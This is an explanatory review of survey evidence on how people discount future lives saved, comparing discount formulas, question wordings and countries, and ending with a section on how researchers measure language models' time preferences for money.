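The table compares both formulas with the survey medians. The last column adds the common hyperbolic formula, 1 + kT with k = 0.2, which the 1994 paper did not test.

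| Delay | Survey median | Rate falling in a straight line | Rate inversely proportional to time | 1 + 0.2T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 years | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 25 years | 6 | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| 50 years | 11 | 31 | 23 | 11 |
| 100 years | 44 | 164 | 39 | 21 |

The researchers judged that the straight line did better up to 25 years and the inverse formula beyond that. The 50-year figures are the fairest test because neither estimate used the Washington data. At 50 years, both formulas predict at least twice as many lives as people wanted.

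The common hyperbolic formula matches the first four medians to the nearest whole number, even though it has only one adjustable constant and the data come from three different surveys. At 100 years, it gives less than half the number that people wanted. Respondents could expect nearly everyone they knew to be dead by then, so their answers may reflect a preference for their own generation as well as for saving lives sooner. But the 100-year median is also much less certain than the others.

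### People who would not switch

With a 25-year delay, 38% of people chose to save 100 lives now over 4,000 later. (The 1991 article gives the largest number offered as 3,000.) With a 100-year delay, 47% chose 100 lives now over 7,000 later. Large minorities also discounted steeply over shorter delays. Over ten years, 28% had annual discount rates above 39%. Over five years, 18% had rates above 72%, which means they would let more than 3,600 people die five years from now to save 100 today.

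The median for 100 years is very imprecise. Half of the sample chose Program A when Program B saved about 4,400 lives, and 47% still did when it saved 7,000. With 442 respondents, the sampling error on a share near one half is nearly five percentage points in each direction, so the true median could be more than 70 later lives for each present one.

Cropper and colleagues found that the share of Washington respondents choosing the earlier programme stayed at about 44% as the number of lives saved in 50 years rose from 1,000 to 15,000. A respondent who would choose the earlier programme at both numbers may have a very high discount rate, or may not be weighing the numbers of lives against each other at all. If 44% chose the earlier programme at 1,000 lives, the median number of future lives judged equal to one life today should be a little under 10, not the 11 published in 1994.

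In the national survey, interviewers asked people who preferred the earlier programme whether they would ever choose the later one. About 9% of those given a five-year delay and 12% of those given a ten-year delay said they never would, however many lives it saved. These people have no indifference point, so the formula cannot be used to calculate a discount rate for them.

Answers to the survey's question about age suggest that some of this stubbornness is unrelated to time. Interviewers offered a choice between curing diseases that kill 20-year-olds and curing diseases that kill 60-year-olds, with all the lives saved immediately. The median respondent treated about seven 60-year-olds as equal to one 20-year-old. But 40% preferred saving 200 people aged 20 to saving 6,000 aged 60, and the same share chose the younger group when its members were aged 40. That is close to the 38% who rejected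 saving 4,000 lives in 25 years. Perhaps around four in ten people answer a telephone question like this by deciding which group matters more and disregarding the numbers.

At the other extreme, about 10% of people chose Program B even when it saved fewer lives than Program A, so their discount rates were negative. Many of them cited a responsibility to future generations. The researchers thought that some might also have chosen it because they believed the government was doing too little for future people.

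Because so many answers were extreme, the average depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. Fitting a normal distribution to the five-year answers gives a mean rate of 27.4%, well above the median of 16.8%, and a standard deviation of 31.4 points. That distribution implies that 19% of people have negative discount rates, about twice the actual share. The medians are a better guide to the typical respondent, though nearly half of the sample gave answers far from them.

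### The reasons people gave

In the Washington and national surveys, interviewers asked people who had always chosen the earlier programme to explain why in their own words. In Washington, 32% said people should live day by day, and 31% said technology would provide a way to save people in the future. Another 15% said the future was uncertain, and only about 7% said the life saved might be their own or a relative's. In the national survey, 23% mentioned technology, even though the delay was only five or ten years.

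The Maryland interviewers instead read out a list of reasons, and 47% of those who had always chosen Program A picked the one stating that future lives "will be saved some other way". These respondents did not believe the interviewer's premise that people will die without a programme. Like the replies about technology, their answer may therefore be no evidence of how much weight they give to a later life.

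In their 1991 article, Cropper and colleagues recalculated the discount rates without the people who gave this reason, whom they called the "have-their-cake-and-eat-it-too" respondents. The mean rate for a 25-year horizon fell from about 8% to 6.5%, and the mean for a 100-year horizon fell from about 3% to 2.7%. In their straight-line model, the yearly rate a century from now fell from 1.7% to zero.

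It is hard to say whether this correction is too large or too small. It removes people only from the high end, so it would lower the mean even if the reason they gave was not their real one. But it also misses people, because interviewers asked for reasons only from those who had chosen Program A twice. Someone who switched to Program B when it saved 400 lives instead of 200, because they expected medicine to save half of its beneficiaries anyway, was still counted as an ordinary discounter. So were people who privately doubted that the programme would work.

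People who always chose the later programme gave simpler explanations. In Washington, half of them said they wanted to make the future better, and 29% pointed out that the later programme saved more lives.

### Age, children and self-interest

Older respondents had higher discount rates, as one would expect if self-interest affected the answers. Among respondents asked about delays of 25 years or more, each additional ten years of age raised the rate by 0.69 percentage points. For delays of five or ten years, the increase was one percentage point, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker.

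Having children under 18 at home raised the discount rate by 1.45 points for delays of 25 years or more, but made no significant difference for delays of five or ten years. Cropper and colleagues reasoned that in five years a respondent's children will still be children who need protection, whereas in 25 years they will be adults. This gives parents a reason to prefer the earlier programme only if they care more about their children when they are young.

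The national survey also asked people directly about self-interest, with a different result. The 40% who said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families were no more likely than the others to choose Program A. People may not know, or may not admit, how far self-interest influences them. In any case, self-interest cannot explain much of the discount. Over the longer delays, a 70-year-old's rate would be only about 2.7 points higher than a 30-year-old's, while the standard deviation among people of the same age and background was about 6 points.

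Black respondents had higher discount rates than others, by about 3 percentage points over the longer delays and 6.5 over the shorter ones, after controlling for income and education. The researchers suggested cultural factors or shorter life expectancy as possible explanations but tested neither. Income and education made no difference. Poorer people tend to discount money more steeply, but the researchers pointed out that this gives them no reason to do the same with strangers' lives.

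### Lives and money

The national survey also asked people to imagine winning a lottery and choosing between $10,000 now and $30,000 in five or ten years. A follow-up question changed the later amount. The median discount rate for money was 20% over five years, a little above the 16.8% for lives. Over ten years it was about 10%, compared with 11.2% for lives.

Although these medians are similar, people disagreed much more about lives than about money. In the straight-line model, the standard deviation of the starting rate was 26 points for lives and 13 for money. People who always took the $10,000 now also had higher discount rates for lives, which suggests that the two have something in common, perhaps impatience or a general distrust of promises about the future.

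The money medians may partly reflect the opening offer. Tripling $10,000 amounts to 22% a year over five years and 11% over ten. Both rates are within two points of the corresponding median, as one would expect if people took the first offer as a hint about what was reasonable. The starting rate for lives also depended on the order of the questions. It was 37% among people who answered the money questions first and 30% among those who began with lives. Cropper and colleagues called this effect slight, but the seven-point gap is about twice the gap between the median rates for lives and money over five years.

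They found it comforting that the public seemed to agree with OMB that lives should be discounted, and at the same average rate as money. But the comparison gives OMB less support than they suggest. It covers only delays of five and ten years, whereas asbestos cancers take 20 or 30 years to develop. The postponement argument for equal rates is based on what a planner can earn on unspent money, so it doesn't depend on how soon lottery winners want their winnings. And if agencies did adopt the public's five-year rate for money, they would have to discount the costs of their rules at 20% too.

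### The same kind of question in other countries

Johannesson and Johansson (1996), in *The discounting of lives saved in future generations*, asked 850 people in Sweden to choose between saving lives in their own generation and in future generations. They divided the sample into three groups, with delays of 20, 50 and 100 years. The estimated discount rates were 25%, 12% and 8% a year, respectively.

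The rate again falls as the delay grows, but it is far higher than in the United States. Compounded annually over a century, a rate of 8% makes one life now worth about 2,200 later ones, roughly 50 times the Maryland figure. Wording may explain some of the difference, because the Swedish question compared the respondent's own generation with others, while the Maryland question mentioned only dates.

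The estimation method may also matter. Johannesson and Johansson fitted a logistic regression, which is a single smooth curve through all the answers, and used it to estimate the number of future lives at which half of the sample would switch. If a large group chooses the present whatever the number, the curve becomes nearly flat and the estimate can be very high. A few more such people in Sweden than in Maryland could have made the Swedish estimate much higher, even if typical Swedes and typical Americans differed little.

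British researchers also concluded that the rate is not constant. Cairns and van der Pol, in *Constant and decreasing timing aversion for saving lives*, used answers from the general public to compare a constant rate with two formulas in which it falls, and found substantial evidence for a falling rate. *Saving future lives* made a similar comparison of three formulas, and a constant rate again fitted worse than either alternative. The surveys agree on this point, but they all asked people to trade present lives against future ones in much the same way. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, found that many other ways of asking revealed no preference for the present generation.

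The steepest discounts over short delays came from poorer countries. Poulos and Whittington (2000), in *Time preferences for life-saving programs*, surveyed people in six less developed countries in Africa, Eastern Europe and Asia. The survey compared saving lives now with saving lives two to ten years later, according to *Explaining environmental health behaviors*, a later study of discount rates in rural India. Rates differed significantly between the countries but were much higher than in the United States and Western Europe, and they changed with the length of the delay.

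Because discount rates fall as the delay grows, the rates from poorer countries are best compared with the American medians for five and ten years, 16.8% and 11.2%, rather than the lower medians for 25 years or more. Someone who counts all lives equally could still have good reason to choose the earlier programme if governments often abandon programmes, or if many people are dying of diseases that a clinic could treat this year. High rates in poorer countries therefore do not necessarily mean that people there care less about the future.

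Poulos and Whittington concluded that standard economic analyses of development projects represent people's time preferences poorly. In a working paper the year before, *Individuals' Rates of Time Preference for Life-Saving Programs in Developing Countries*, they had written only that this was "probably" so. The finding is a problem for development agencies only if their discount rates are meant to reflect what people say about lives, rather than the return on capital.

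In *Rates of Time Preferences for Saving Lives in the Hazardous Waste Site Context*, Alberini, Tonin and Turvani (2009) asked residents in Italy to choose between saving 100 lives now and a varying number later. The choices concerned hazardous waste, a setting Cropper and colleagues had avoided. Assuming a constant rate, Alberini and colleagues estimated a discount of 12% a year. Over ten years, the shortest delay in the survey, this makes about 3.3 later lives equivalent to one now, close to the American median of 3.1. A hyperbolic formula gave a similar weight at ten years and less discounting at longer delays.

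They then compared two plans for cleaning up a heavily contaminated area. The less permanent plan was more cost-effective because the estimated discount rates were so high. At a constant 12% discount rate, a life saved in 25 years has only 5% of the weight of one saved now, so most of the benefit of a lasting clean-up counts for little.

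## How the question changes the answer

Nearly all the surveys that found steep discounting asked people to choose between some lives now and more lives later. In 2003 Frederick examined how much of the discount came from asking the question that way. He gave 401 people several versions of a question about present and future lives, and their answers implied very different discount rates depending on the version. In many versions, the answers showed no preference for the present generation.

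### An equal split between generations

One version offered registered voters and students two programmes that would each save 300 lives. The first would save all 300 in "your generation". The second would save 100 in the respondent's own generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. Four in five people chose the second, according to Graham, Bland and colleagues (2017), in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?*

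Discounting predicts the opposite. If a life in the next generation has weight w, and a life in the one after that has weight w², the second programme is worth

100 × (1 + w + w²)

present lives. This is less than 300 whenever w is below 1, so anyone with a positive discount rate, however small, should choose the first programme. Taking a generation as 25 years, the American medians give a later life a weight of 0.16 after one generation and 0.09 after two. The equal split is then worth only 125 present lives.

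The answers show that most people will not leave later generations with nothing when they can share without saving fewer lives in total. They don't give a discount rate, or show that 80% of people have a negative one. Someone who counts every life equally is indifferent between the two programmes and can choose on other grounds, such as fairness. Someone who does discount future lives could make the same choice if they cared enough about fairness.

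Frederick attributed the differences between versions to the considerations, including uncertainty, that each wording evokes or suppresses. A phrase like "25 years from now" prompts people to think about future medical advances, as some respondents in the American surveys did. The equal-split question gives no dates, so technical progress is less likely to come to mind. It also describes the beneficiaries by their family relationship to the respondent, whereas the Maryland question leaves them anonymous. And it lets respondents help everyone, while a choice between 100 lives now and 200 later leaves one group with nothing.

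### Three generations in Britain

Between 2013 and 2015, Graham and colleagues at the University of York asked nearly 10,000 British adults a fuller version of this question, as part of a national survey in which interviewers visit randomly chosen households. The interviewers said the government was considering three health policies but could afford only one. All three would start next year, run for 30 years and cost the same.

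The present-first policy would save 3 million lives in the respondent's own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. The future-only policy would save nobody in the respondent's own generation and 3 million people in each of the next two. The equal policy would save 2 million in each generation.

Most people chose the equal policy, but the researchers worried that they had chosen it simply because it looked fair. So they asked new respondents a second version, in which a rising policy that would save 1 million, 2 million and 3 million lives replaced the equal one. They also wondered whether the thought of grandchildren dying had swayed people, so they later asked both versions again, this time about preventing disastrous floods that damage buildings and infrastructure.

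| Question | Present-first | Future-only | Equal or rising | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, with the equal policy | 13% | 26% | 54% | 8% |
| Lives, with the rising policy | 23% | 22% | 51% | 5% |
| Floods, with the equal policy | 29% | 26% | 40% | 6% |
| Floods, with the rising policy | 32% | 21% | 40% | 8% |

Each health policy saves 6 million lives in total. Someone with a positive discount rate should therefore choose the present-first policy, and someone with a negative rate should choose the future-only policy. No discount rate makes the equal policy or the rising policy the single best choice, yet one of these two was always the most popular answer.

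Both policies may be popular partly because they are middle options. They give the present generation less than the present-first policy does and more than the future-only policy, and people who are unsure often choose a middle option. That would help explain why support fell only from 54% to 51% when the researchers replaced equal benefits with rising ones.

The rising policy is the present-first policy in reverse, so a wish for equality gives no reason to prefer either. People preferred the rising policy by 51% to 23% when the question was about lives, but by only 40% to 32% when it was about floods. They answered the flood questions after a winter of exceptional flooding, which may have made them keener to protect themselves or more worried about what later generations will face.

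The 2013 edition of the British Treasury's Green Book assumed that people want benefits sooner and would rather leave costs to future generations. If that means the public would direct most of the benefit to itself, the survey is good evidence against the assumption. Graham and colleagues calculated that, at the Treasury's 3.5% discount rate, the present-first policy was worth about 1.3 times as much as the equal policy and 1.9 times as much as the rising one. But fewer than one in four people chose the present-first policy when asked about lives, and fewer than one in three when asked about floods.

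The survey is much weaker evidence that people do not discount at all. Respondents never had to choose between fewer lives now and more lives later, so their answers don't show how many future lives they would consider equal to one life today. They also gave up nothing of their own. The generations overlap too. A 60-year-old's children and grandchildren are probably alive already, and the future-only policy might save people she knows, so she could choose it and still care little about strangers born a century from now.

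Family ties can't be the whole explanation, though. People who had never been responsible for a child were more likely than parents of grown children to put their own generation first on the health question, but 87% of them did not do so in the first version, and 73% did not in the second. The effect of parenthood was roughly the opposite of the American one, where having children at home raised the discount rate over long delays. Perhaps parents think of their children as people to protect today when asked about dates, and as the future when asked about generations.

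### Saving lives in a sequence

The preference for spreading benefits also appears without any mention of generations. Guyse, Keller and Huynh (2020), in *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, asked 101 students at an American university to rate three ways of saving 24 lives "for sure". One would save all 24 this year, another eight a year for three years, and the last all 24 in the third year. The study had eight scenarios in all, which varied the number of lives (24 or 600), the starting date (this year or 15 years from now) and whether lives were saved or lost.

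Someone who discounts future lives at any positive rate should rate saving everyone this year highest, spreading the lives saved evenly across the years second, and saving everyone in the third year lowest. Only two students rated the options in this order in all eight scenarios, and 67 never did. Between 55% and 62% of students rated the even spread best, depending on the scenario. Someone who doesn't discount future lives should rate all three options equally, but no student did so in every scenario.

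When people choose between sequences, they can care about how the saved lives are spread over time. Standard discounting adds up the discounted lives, so saving eight people next year adds the same value however many people the programme saves this year. Most of the students evidently valued those eight lives differently depending on how many the programme saved this year. A single choice between saving lives now and saving lives later can't reveal this, because neither option spreads the lives over time.

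Guyse and colleagues described the ratings with a formula by the economists George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, which adds two terms to the total. One depends on how far a programme runs behind or ahead of an even spread, and the other on the size of that gap in either direction. A programme that saves all 24 people this year is 16 ahead of the even spread after one year and 8 ahead after two. A programme that saves them all in the third year is 8 behind and then 16 behind. Counting each life as one unit, the three values are

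- all this year: 24 − 24β + 24σ
- eight a year: 24
- all in the third year: 24 + 24β + 24σ

A positive β means a person likes programmes to improve over time, and a negative σ means they dislike unevenness. The even spread scores highest if σ is negative and larger in size than β. When the researchers fitted the formula to each student separately, σ was negative for 78 of the 101, and for 68 the dislike of unevenness was the stronger influence.

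This does not prove that the students had no discount, because spreading the lives saved evenly over three years is only slightly worse for someone who discounts future lives. At 16.8% a year, the highest of the American medians, saving eight people a year for three years is worth 20.5 lives now, compared with 24 for saving everyone at once. A student with that discount rate might accept the loss for the sake of evenness. The instructions may also have encouraged a preference for evenness by asking students to rate each "distribution of lives", which makes evenness sound like the point.

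The ratings for deaths are harder to reconcile with a stable discount. Someone who discounts should want to postpone 24 deaths to the third year. But in all four scenarios about deaths, more students (by one to six percentage points) gave the top rating to having all the deaths in the first year than to having them all in the last. Guyse and colleagues suggested that people may dislike waiting for an outcome, good or bad, to be settled.

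### Uncertainty and sympathy

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Frederick proposed uncertainty as a reason for the discount but did not test it directly. In their first study, 246 Americans chose between saving one person now for certain and a chance of saving ten people in the future. The chance rose in steps from 0% to 100%. Someone who counted all lives equally would switch to the future group once the chance passed 10%, because the expected number saved would then be more than one.

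Law and colleagues' coefficients imply that, when the ten people would live 100 years from now, the typical participant chose to save them only if the chance of success was at least about 80%. That is eight expected lives for one life now, or a discount rate of 2.1% a year. The Maryland median for the same delay was 44 lives, or 3.8%. Stating the odds may have removed some of the doubts that inflated the Maryland figure, but participants could also have thought ten lives was a lot because the question never offered more.

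Uncertainty does not explain the whole preference, at least if participants believed what they read. Even when told success was certain, the typical participant chose to save one person now over ten people living 1,000 years or more from now. This need not mean a high yearly discount rate, because over 1,000 years a rate of 0.23% is enough to make one life now equal to ten later.

People may also feel less for those who will suffer later. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno (2024) ran four experiments with 4,698 people in the United States. In the first, participants read about a woman who breaks her ankle while jogging, either in the present or 25 years from now. Those who read about the future injury were about a quarter of a standard deviation less distressed, but their estimates of her pain were not reliably lower. The second experiment used breathing trouble and found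 much the same. In Frederick's (2006) framework, participants expected a similar loss of utility but cared less about it, which comes close to pure time preference.

The effect on behaviour was small. In the third experiment, participants could give up to $20 to a charity that fights air pollution. Those told it would help people today gave an average of $10.50, and those told it would help people 200 years from now gave $9.89, or 6% less. If they had weighed future lives as the Maryland respondents did, the second group would have given almost nothing. But each person saw only one version, so nobody had to choose between helping present people and helping future ones.

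Coleman and DeSteno concluded that weaker empathy explained the smaller gifts. The statistics fit that explanation, but participants reported their empathy after deciding how much to give, so those who gave less may have played down their concern to justify their decision.

In the last experiment, some participants spent 30 seconds imagining Mary suffering 200 years from now, including her face and the sounds she would make. They felt about as much empathy as people who read about Mary suffering in the present. This shows that a little effort can close the gap in empathy between present and future suffering. It doesn't show that the gap exists because people picture the future less vividly, since nobody did the same exercise for a present-day Mary.

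Participants in the second experiment also rated whether they would rather treat three people with a respiratory disease now or 300 people in 50 years. The average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 (definitely the three) to 7 (definitely the 300), so people leaned towards the three, which suggests a discount rate above 9% a year. Those who had just read a few sentences about the imaginary Mary being ill in 2048 leaned that way less strongly than those who had read about her being ill in the present. They were also more willing to agree that future lives should count equally with present ones.

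### How many generations count

*Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) asked people how far ahead concern should reach, instead of asking them to trade lives. Its five studies involved 3,876 Americans. The title refers to a principle of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, Confederacy that people should consider how each decision will affect the seventh generation to come.

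One study asked how many future generations people should have in mind when making collective decisions, counting 25 years as a generation. About a fifth of participants had expressed strong and equal concern for people 1,000 years ahead and for those much further away. Their average answer was 19 generations, while everyone else's was nine. In another sample, which was asked about government decisions, the averages were 14 and eight. The answers varied so widely that a minority of very large numbers probably raised these averages. The question also opened with the statement that protecting the world for future generations was a "universal value", which makes a low number awkward to give.

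The results depended heavily on whether giving more concern to one generation left less for others. When participants had 100 points of moral concern to divide between the present generation and the next 100 generations, they gave more than half to the present. Another study let participants score each of the next 50 generations separately from 0 to 3, with no limit on the total. Roughly four in five did not show equal concern for distant generations. Their average score stayed above 1 for the first seven generations and fell to 0.92 for the eighth.

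People living two centuries from now received a concern score of 0.92, which Law and colleagues described as near-zero concern, although it is almost a third of the maximum. In the American surveys, a life saved only one century from now counted for a fiftieth as much as a life saved today. A concern score is not a discount factor, and people can give high scores without giving anything up. Even so, it would be hard to guess from the scores that people would sacrifice dozens of later lives to save one now.

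The same study tested a way to reduce this discounting. Participants imagined dropping a glass bottle on a hiking trail and decided whether to pick up the pieces before a child came along. They then read that "harm is harm, whenever it occurs" and were given three principles, one of which was that future lives have as much value as present ones. Finally, they spent two or three minutes writing about what they could do for future people. The exercise comes from the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

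People who did the exercise showed concern for people up to 1,000 years ahead, compared with 250 years for those who did not. Average concern rose by only about a third of a standard deviation, but concern falls so slowly from one distant generation to the next that a small rise in the scores moves the cut-off by centuries. Participants gave their answers immediately after being told what to think, and the researchers did not test whether the change lasted. The exercise also raised concern for the present generation, so participants had not simply moved their sympathy from present to future people.

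### A stable discount or an answer made on the spot

A stable discount for future lives could fit these results if some questions also prompt a wish to be fair, which masks the discount. This could explain the equal split and the students who preferred to save eight people a year. It cannot explain why British respondents preferred the rising policy to its mirror image, or why about a quarter chose the future-only policy for lives. At the American medians, that policy is worth 0.75 million present lives and the present-first policy 3.4 million. Someone with such a discount would give up more than three-quarters of the benefit by choosing an unfair policy that leaves their own generation with nothing.

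Doubts about the later programme explain only part of the discount. Most of it remained when Cropper and colleagues left out respondents who did not believe that future people would die without a programme, and participants who knew the exact odds still wanted about eight expected lives saved in a century for one saved now. *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, Frederick's dissertation, questioned whether people really care much less about future generations. People may count all lives equally, but their doubts about the programme don't seem to be enough to explain why their answers to the usual question suggest otherwise.

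The evidence better fits the idea that people work out an answer when asked, using whatever the question brings to mind. On average, participants who read about Mary's illness in 2048 leaned slightly towards agreeing that future lives should count equally, yet they also leaned towards treating three people now over 300 later. One discount rate can't easily explain both answers. Discount rates are also inconsistent outside decisions about lives. Frederick and colleagues found "spectacular variation" in them across three decades of research on choices over time.

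Some people seem to be consistently more concerned about the future than others, even though the wording of a question can change what most people choose. Older people leaned more towards the present in the American surveys and in every version of the British one. The fifth of Americans with equal concern for distant generations gave later people more weight on all the measures that Law and colleagues tried.

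The discount rate for lives that a regulator gets from a public survey therefore depends on the question asked. The Maryland question suits an agency that must choose between two programmes with benefits at different dates. A ban on asbestos, however, would prevent some deaths every year for decades. That is closer to the sequences that the students rated, and when rating those, most people cared more about spreading the benefits than about having them early.

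## How a language model's discount rate is measured, and what it is for money

Researchers measure a language model's discount rate by forced choice, as Cropper and colleagues did with Maryland households, but nearly all the work on models has used money instead of lives. Models are convenient subjects because a researcher can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in separate conversations without one reply affecting the next. But a model has nothing to spend money on, so it is unclear how to interpret its choice between $100 now and $120 next year.

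### From repeated choices to a discount curve

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave a model two outcomes labelled A and B, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only a letter as the reply. To measure discounting, they offered a choice between $1,000 now and another sum later. The later sum ranged from $500 to $30,000, and the delay from one month to 60.

A language model generates its words partly at random, so the same question can produce A in one conversation and B in the next. Some models also produce an option more often because of its position. Mazeika and colleagues therefore repeated each question, swapped the order of the options, and pooled the replies.

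For example, a model might choose $1,200 in a year over $1,000 now in 30% of its replies, and $1,500 over $1,000 in 70%. The researchers would fit a logistic curve to these shares, as Johannesson and Johansson did with the answers from their Swedish survey. The curve crosses 50% at about $1,350, the indifference point. The discount factor is 1,000/1,350, or 0.74, and the discount rate is ln(1.35), or 30% a year.

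Repeating this for every delay gives a series of discount factors. The researchers then check whether an exponential or a hyperbolic formula fits them better. As with lives, the longer delays distinguish the two. If both formulas match the example at 12 months, the amount required after 60 months is about $4,480 under the exponential formula but only $2,750 under the hyperbolic one.

The hyperbolic formula closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but the exponential formula fitted them poorly. The higher models scored on a standard test of knowledge, the better the hyperbolic formula fitted their answers and the worse the exponential formula did. Mazeika and colleagues took this to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future.

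The shape of a discount curve doesn't determine its steepness. Someone who discounts hyperbolically with a large enough k still cares very little about next year. If the hyperbolic formula fits clearly better within five years, that even hints at steep discounting somewhere in that period, because the two formulas give similar results when discounting is shallow. A patient model that required $1,050 after one year in place of $1,000 now would require $1,276 after five years under the exponential formula and $1,250 under the hyperbolic one, and few experiments could detect that difference.

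### Models with no consistent curve

Mazeika and colleagues left out of their main analysis any model whose answers did not form a consistent discount curve. A model can fail this test by choosing the later sum equally often at every amount, which makes the logistic curve flat, with no meaningful crossing point. It can also fail by requiring a larger sum to wait six months than to wait two years, or by always picking option A. When the researcher swaps the order of the options and pools the replies, a model that always picks A has chosen the later sum exactly half the time at every amount, which looks like indifference.

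Excluding these models is reasonable, since no discount rate describes what they do. But the results then cover only the models that behave like discounters, which can be a small part of the sample. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, required that a model never value a delayed $1,000 more highly as the delay grew, and that it prefer some money to none. Only three of their nine models passed, including GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. Cropper and colleagues, by contrast, kept the people who would never switch in their sample, so those people affect the medians.

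Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, handled the problem better by publishing a reliability score for every model, which measures how consistent its choices were. A perfectly consistent chooser with a given interest rate would always take the money now if the later sum was below some threshold and wait if it was above. The researchers worked out this pattern of choices for each possible rate and found the pattern closest to the model's actual choices. The rate for that pattern was the model's implied interest rate, and the closeness of the match determined the reliability score, with 1 for a perfect match.

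In a separate test of whether the models could do the arithmetic, they told each model which interest rate the user wanted it to apply. All 15 models that took this test chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to be the main reason when a model's ordinary choices are erratic.

### Imitating a person, advising a user, or choosing

A researcher can ask a model to imitate a person, to advise a user, or to state its own choice, and a good answer to one request may be a bad answer to another. Typical people are impatient, so a faithful imitation of one should be too. An adviser should consider what the user could earn elsewhere, so a discount rate near the return on savings is sensible and 100% a year is usually bad advice. When a model states its own choice, there is no obvious standard for judging it.

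Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told the model to assume that it was a survey participant. Fish and colleagues told the model that it was "making a choice for a user". Mazeika and colleagues asked what the model itself would prefer.

A model may answer a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models eight choices between two payments. Option B was always 20 cents in four weeks. Option A was 20 cents in one week in the first question and fell by one cent in each question after that, to 13 cents in the eighth. The model had to give the number of the question at which it would first switch to B.

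DeepSeek's model answered 7, which means that it would choose 15 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, but would not choose 14 cents. This implies a discount rate between 500% and 620% a year. When the researchers asked how it got this answer, the model replied that it had no personal preferences or use for money and had "simulated what a likely human response would be". Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, answered 5 and gave a similar explanation. Google's Gemini answered 6 and at first described this as a "personal valuation" of a 33% return. When questioned further, it described the answer as a hypothetical illustration of a typical human response.

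Another model answered 3 and explained it as advice. It said that waiting three weeks to get 20 cents instead of 18 earns about 3.7% a week, so the user should wait if their own discount rate is lower than that. The researchers had asked all of these models the same eight questions, none of which mentioned a typical person or a user's discount rate.

These are only a few conversations, and a model's explanation of an earlier answer is newly generated text, not a record of how it produced that answer. Gemini's two explanations can't both be right. Still, the transcripts are a good reason not to assume that a model asked "which would you prefer?" will report its own preference.

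Changing the model's role also changed some of the answers. Mazyaki and colleagues tested 12 models with different instructions. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini chose more patiently in the role of a finance minister and less patiently in the role of someone living through a national disaster. When these two models were told to be future-oriented and then present-oriented, their answers moved across most of the range the task allowed. The other ten models' answers moved less, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to think of the future. No model's answers varied much with whether the person lived in Iran, the United States or Europe.

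Ross and colleagues found a related difference in choices about risk. GPT-4's attitude to losses changed differently when it played a teenager or a senior citizen than when it advised one. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent comparison for delay, giving one model all three requests with the same sums of money.

### Early models that wanted the money now

The first studies found models less patient than people. In 2023 Goli and Singh offered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in one month and a larger number up to three years later. The extra tokens amounted to interest of 5% to 200% a year. The models sometimes refused to take part, so before asking anything, the researchers added text to the conversation in which the model agreed to act as a survey participant.

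GPT-3.5 took the later reward 22% of the time, and that share hardly changed as the interest rate rose from 5% to 200%. It did respond to the amounts when both rewards came on the same date. The researchers concluded that it ranked options by date and used size only to break ties, so its answers had no discount rate to estimate.

GPT-4 did respond to interest, but it chose the later payment only when the interest was high. Using English prompts that offered US dollars instead of tokens, Goli and Singh estimated its discount rate at 119% a year with annual compounding, or 78% with continuous compounding. The human studies they used for comparison had found rates of 4% to 30% for dollars.

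Asking GPT-4 to reason before choosing lowered its estimated discount rate from about 170–220% to about 120–150% in results pooled across 22 languages. The lower figures in each range came from languages such as German and Mandarin, in which speakers can describe the future in the present tense. Some researchers have found that people who speak these languages also discount the future less.

Ross and colleagues adapted a task psychologists had designed for people. They asked each model to choose between a smaller sum now and $1,000 after a delay, which ranged from one month to 50 years. They lowered the immediate sum until the model was equally likely to choose either option, and then fitted the hyperbolic formula. All three models that passed the consistency test discounted more steeply than people do.

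### Later models and the going rate of interest

Fish and colleagues tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose on a user's behalf between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years, and explained its reasoning. The researchers repeated every question 20 times. The models' choices implied interest rates from 3.8% to 11.4% a year, and 14 of the 16 were below 8%.

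| Model | One month | Six months | One year | Five years | All delays | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% | 0.84 |

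Most of these rates are close to the 3% and 7% that US regulators use. Over five years they ranged from 3.9% to 12.6%, well below the 20% median for lottery winnings in the American survey. A model that explains its reasoning to a user could easily reach 5% by considering what the $100 would earn in a savings account. Its answer may then reflect a view about interest rates rather than impatience.

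The rates also only partly support hyperbolic discounting, which predicts that the rate falls as the delay gets longer. The rate was lower at one year than at one month for 14 of the 16 models, but higher at five years than at one year for 12 of the 16.

A small fixed charge for waiting, whatever the delay, could explain most of the early fall in the discount rate. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would take about $1.06 extra to wait one month for $100, which is 56 cents more than the 50 cents implied by its five-year rate of 6%. Fish and colleagues suggested that models might be allowing for the inconvenience of a delayed payment. In one of its 20 replies, Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned down $105 in a month, partly because the extra $5 was not worth the trouble of keeping track of the payment. Adding a fixed charge like this would make someone with a constant discount rate look like a hyperbolic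 discounter over short delays.

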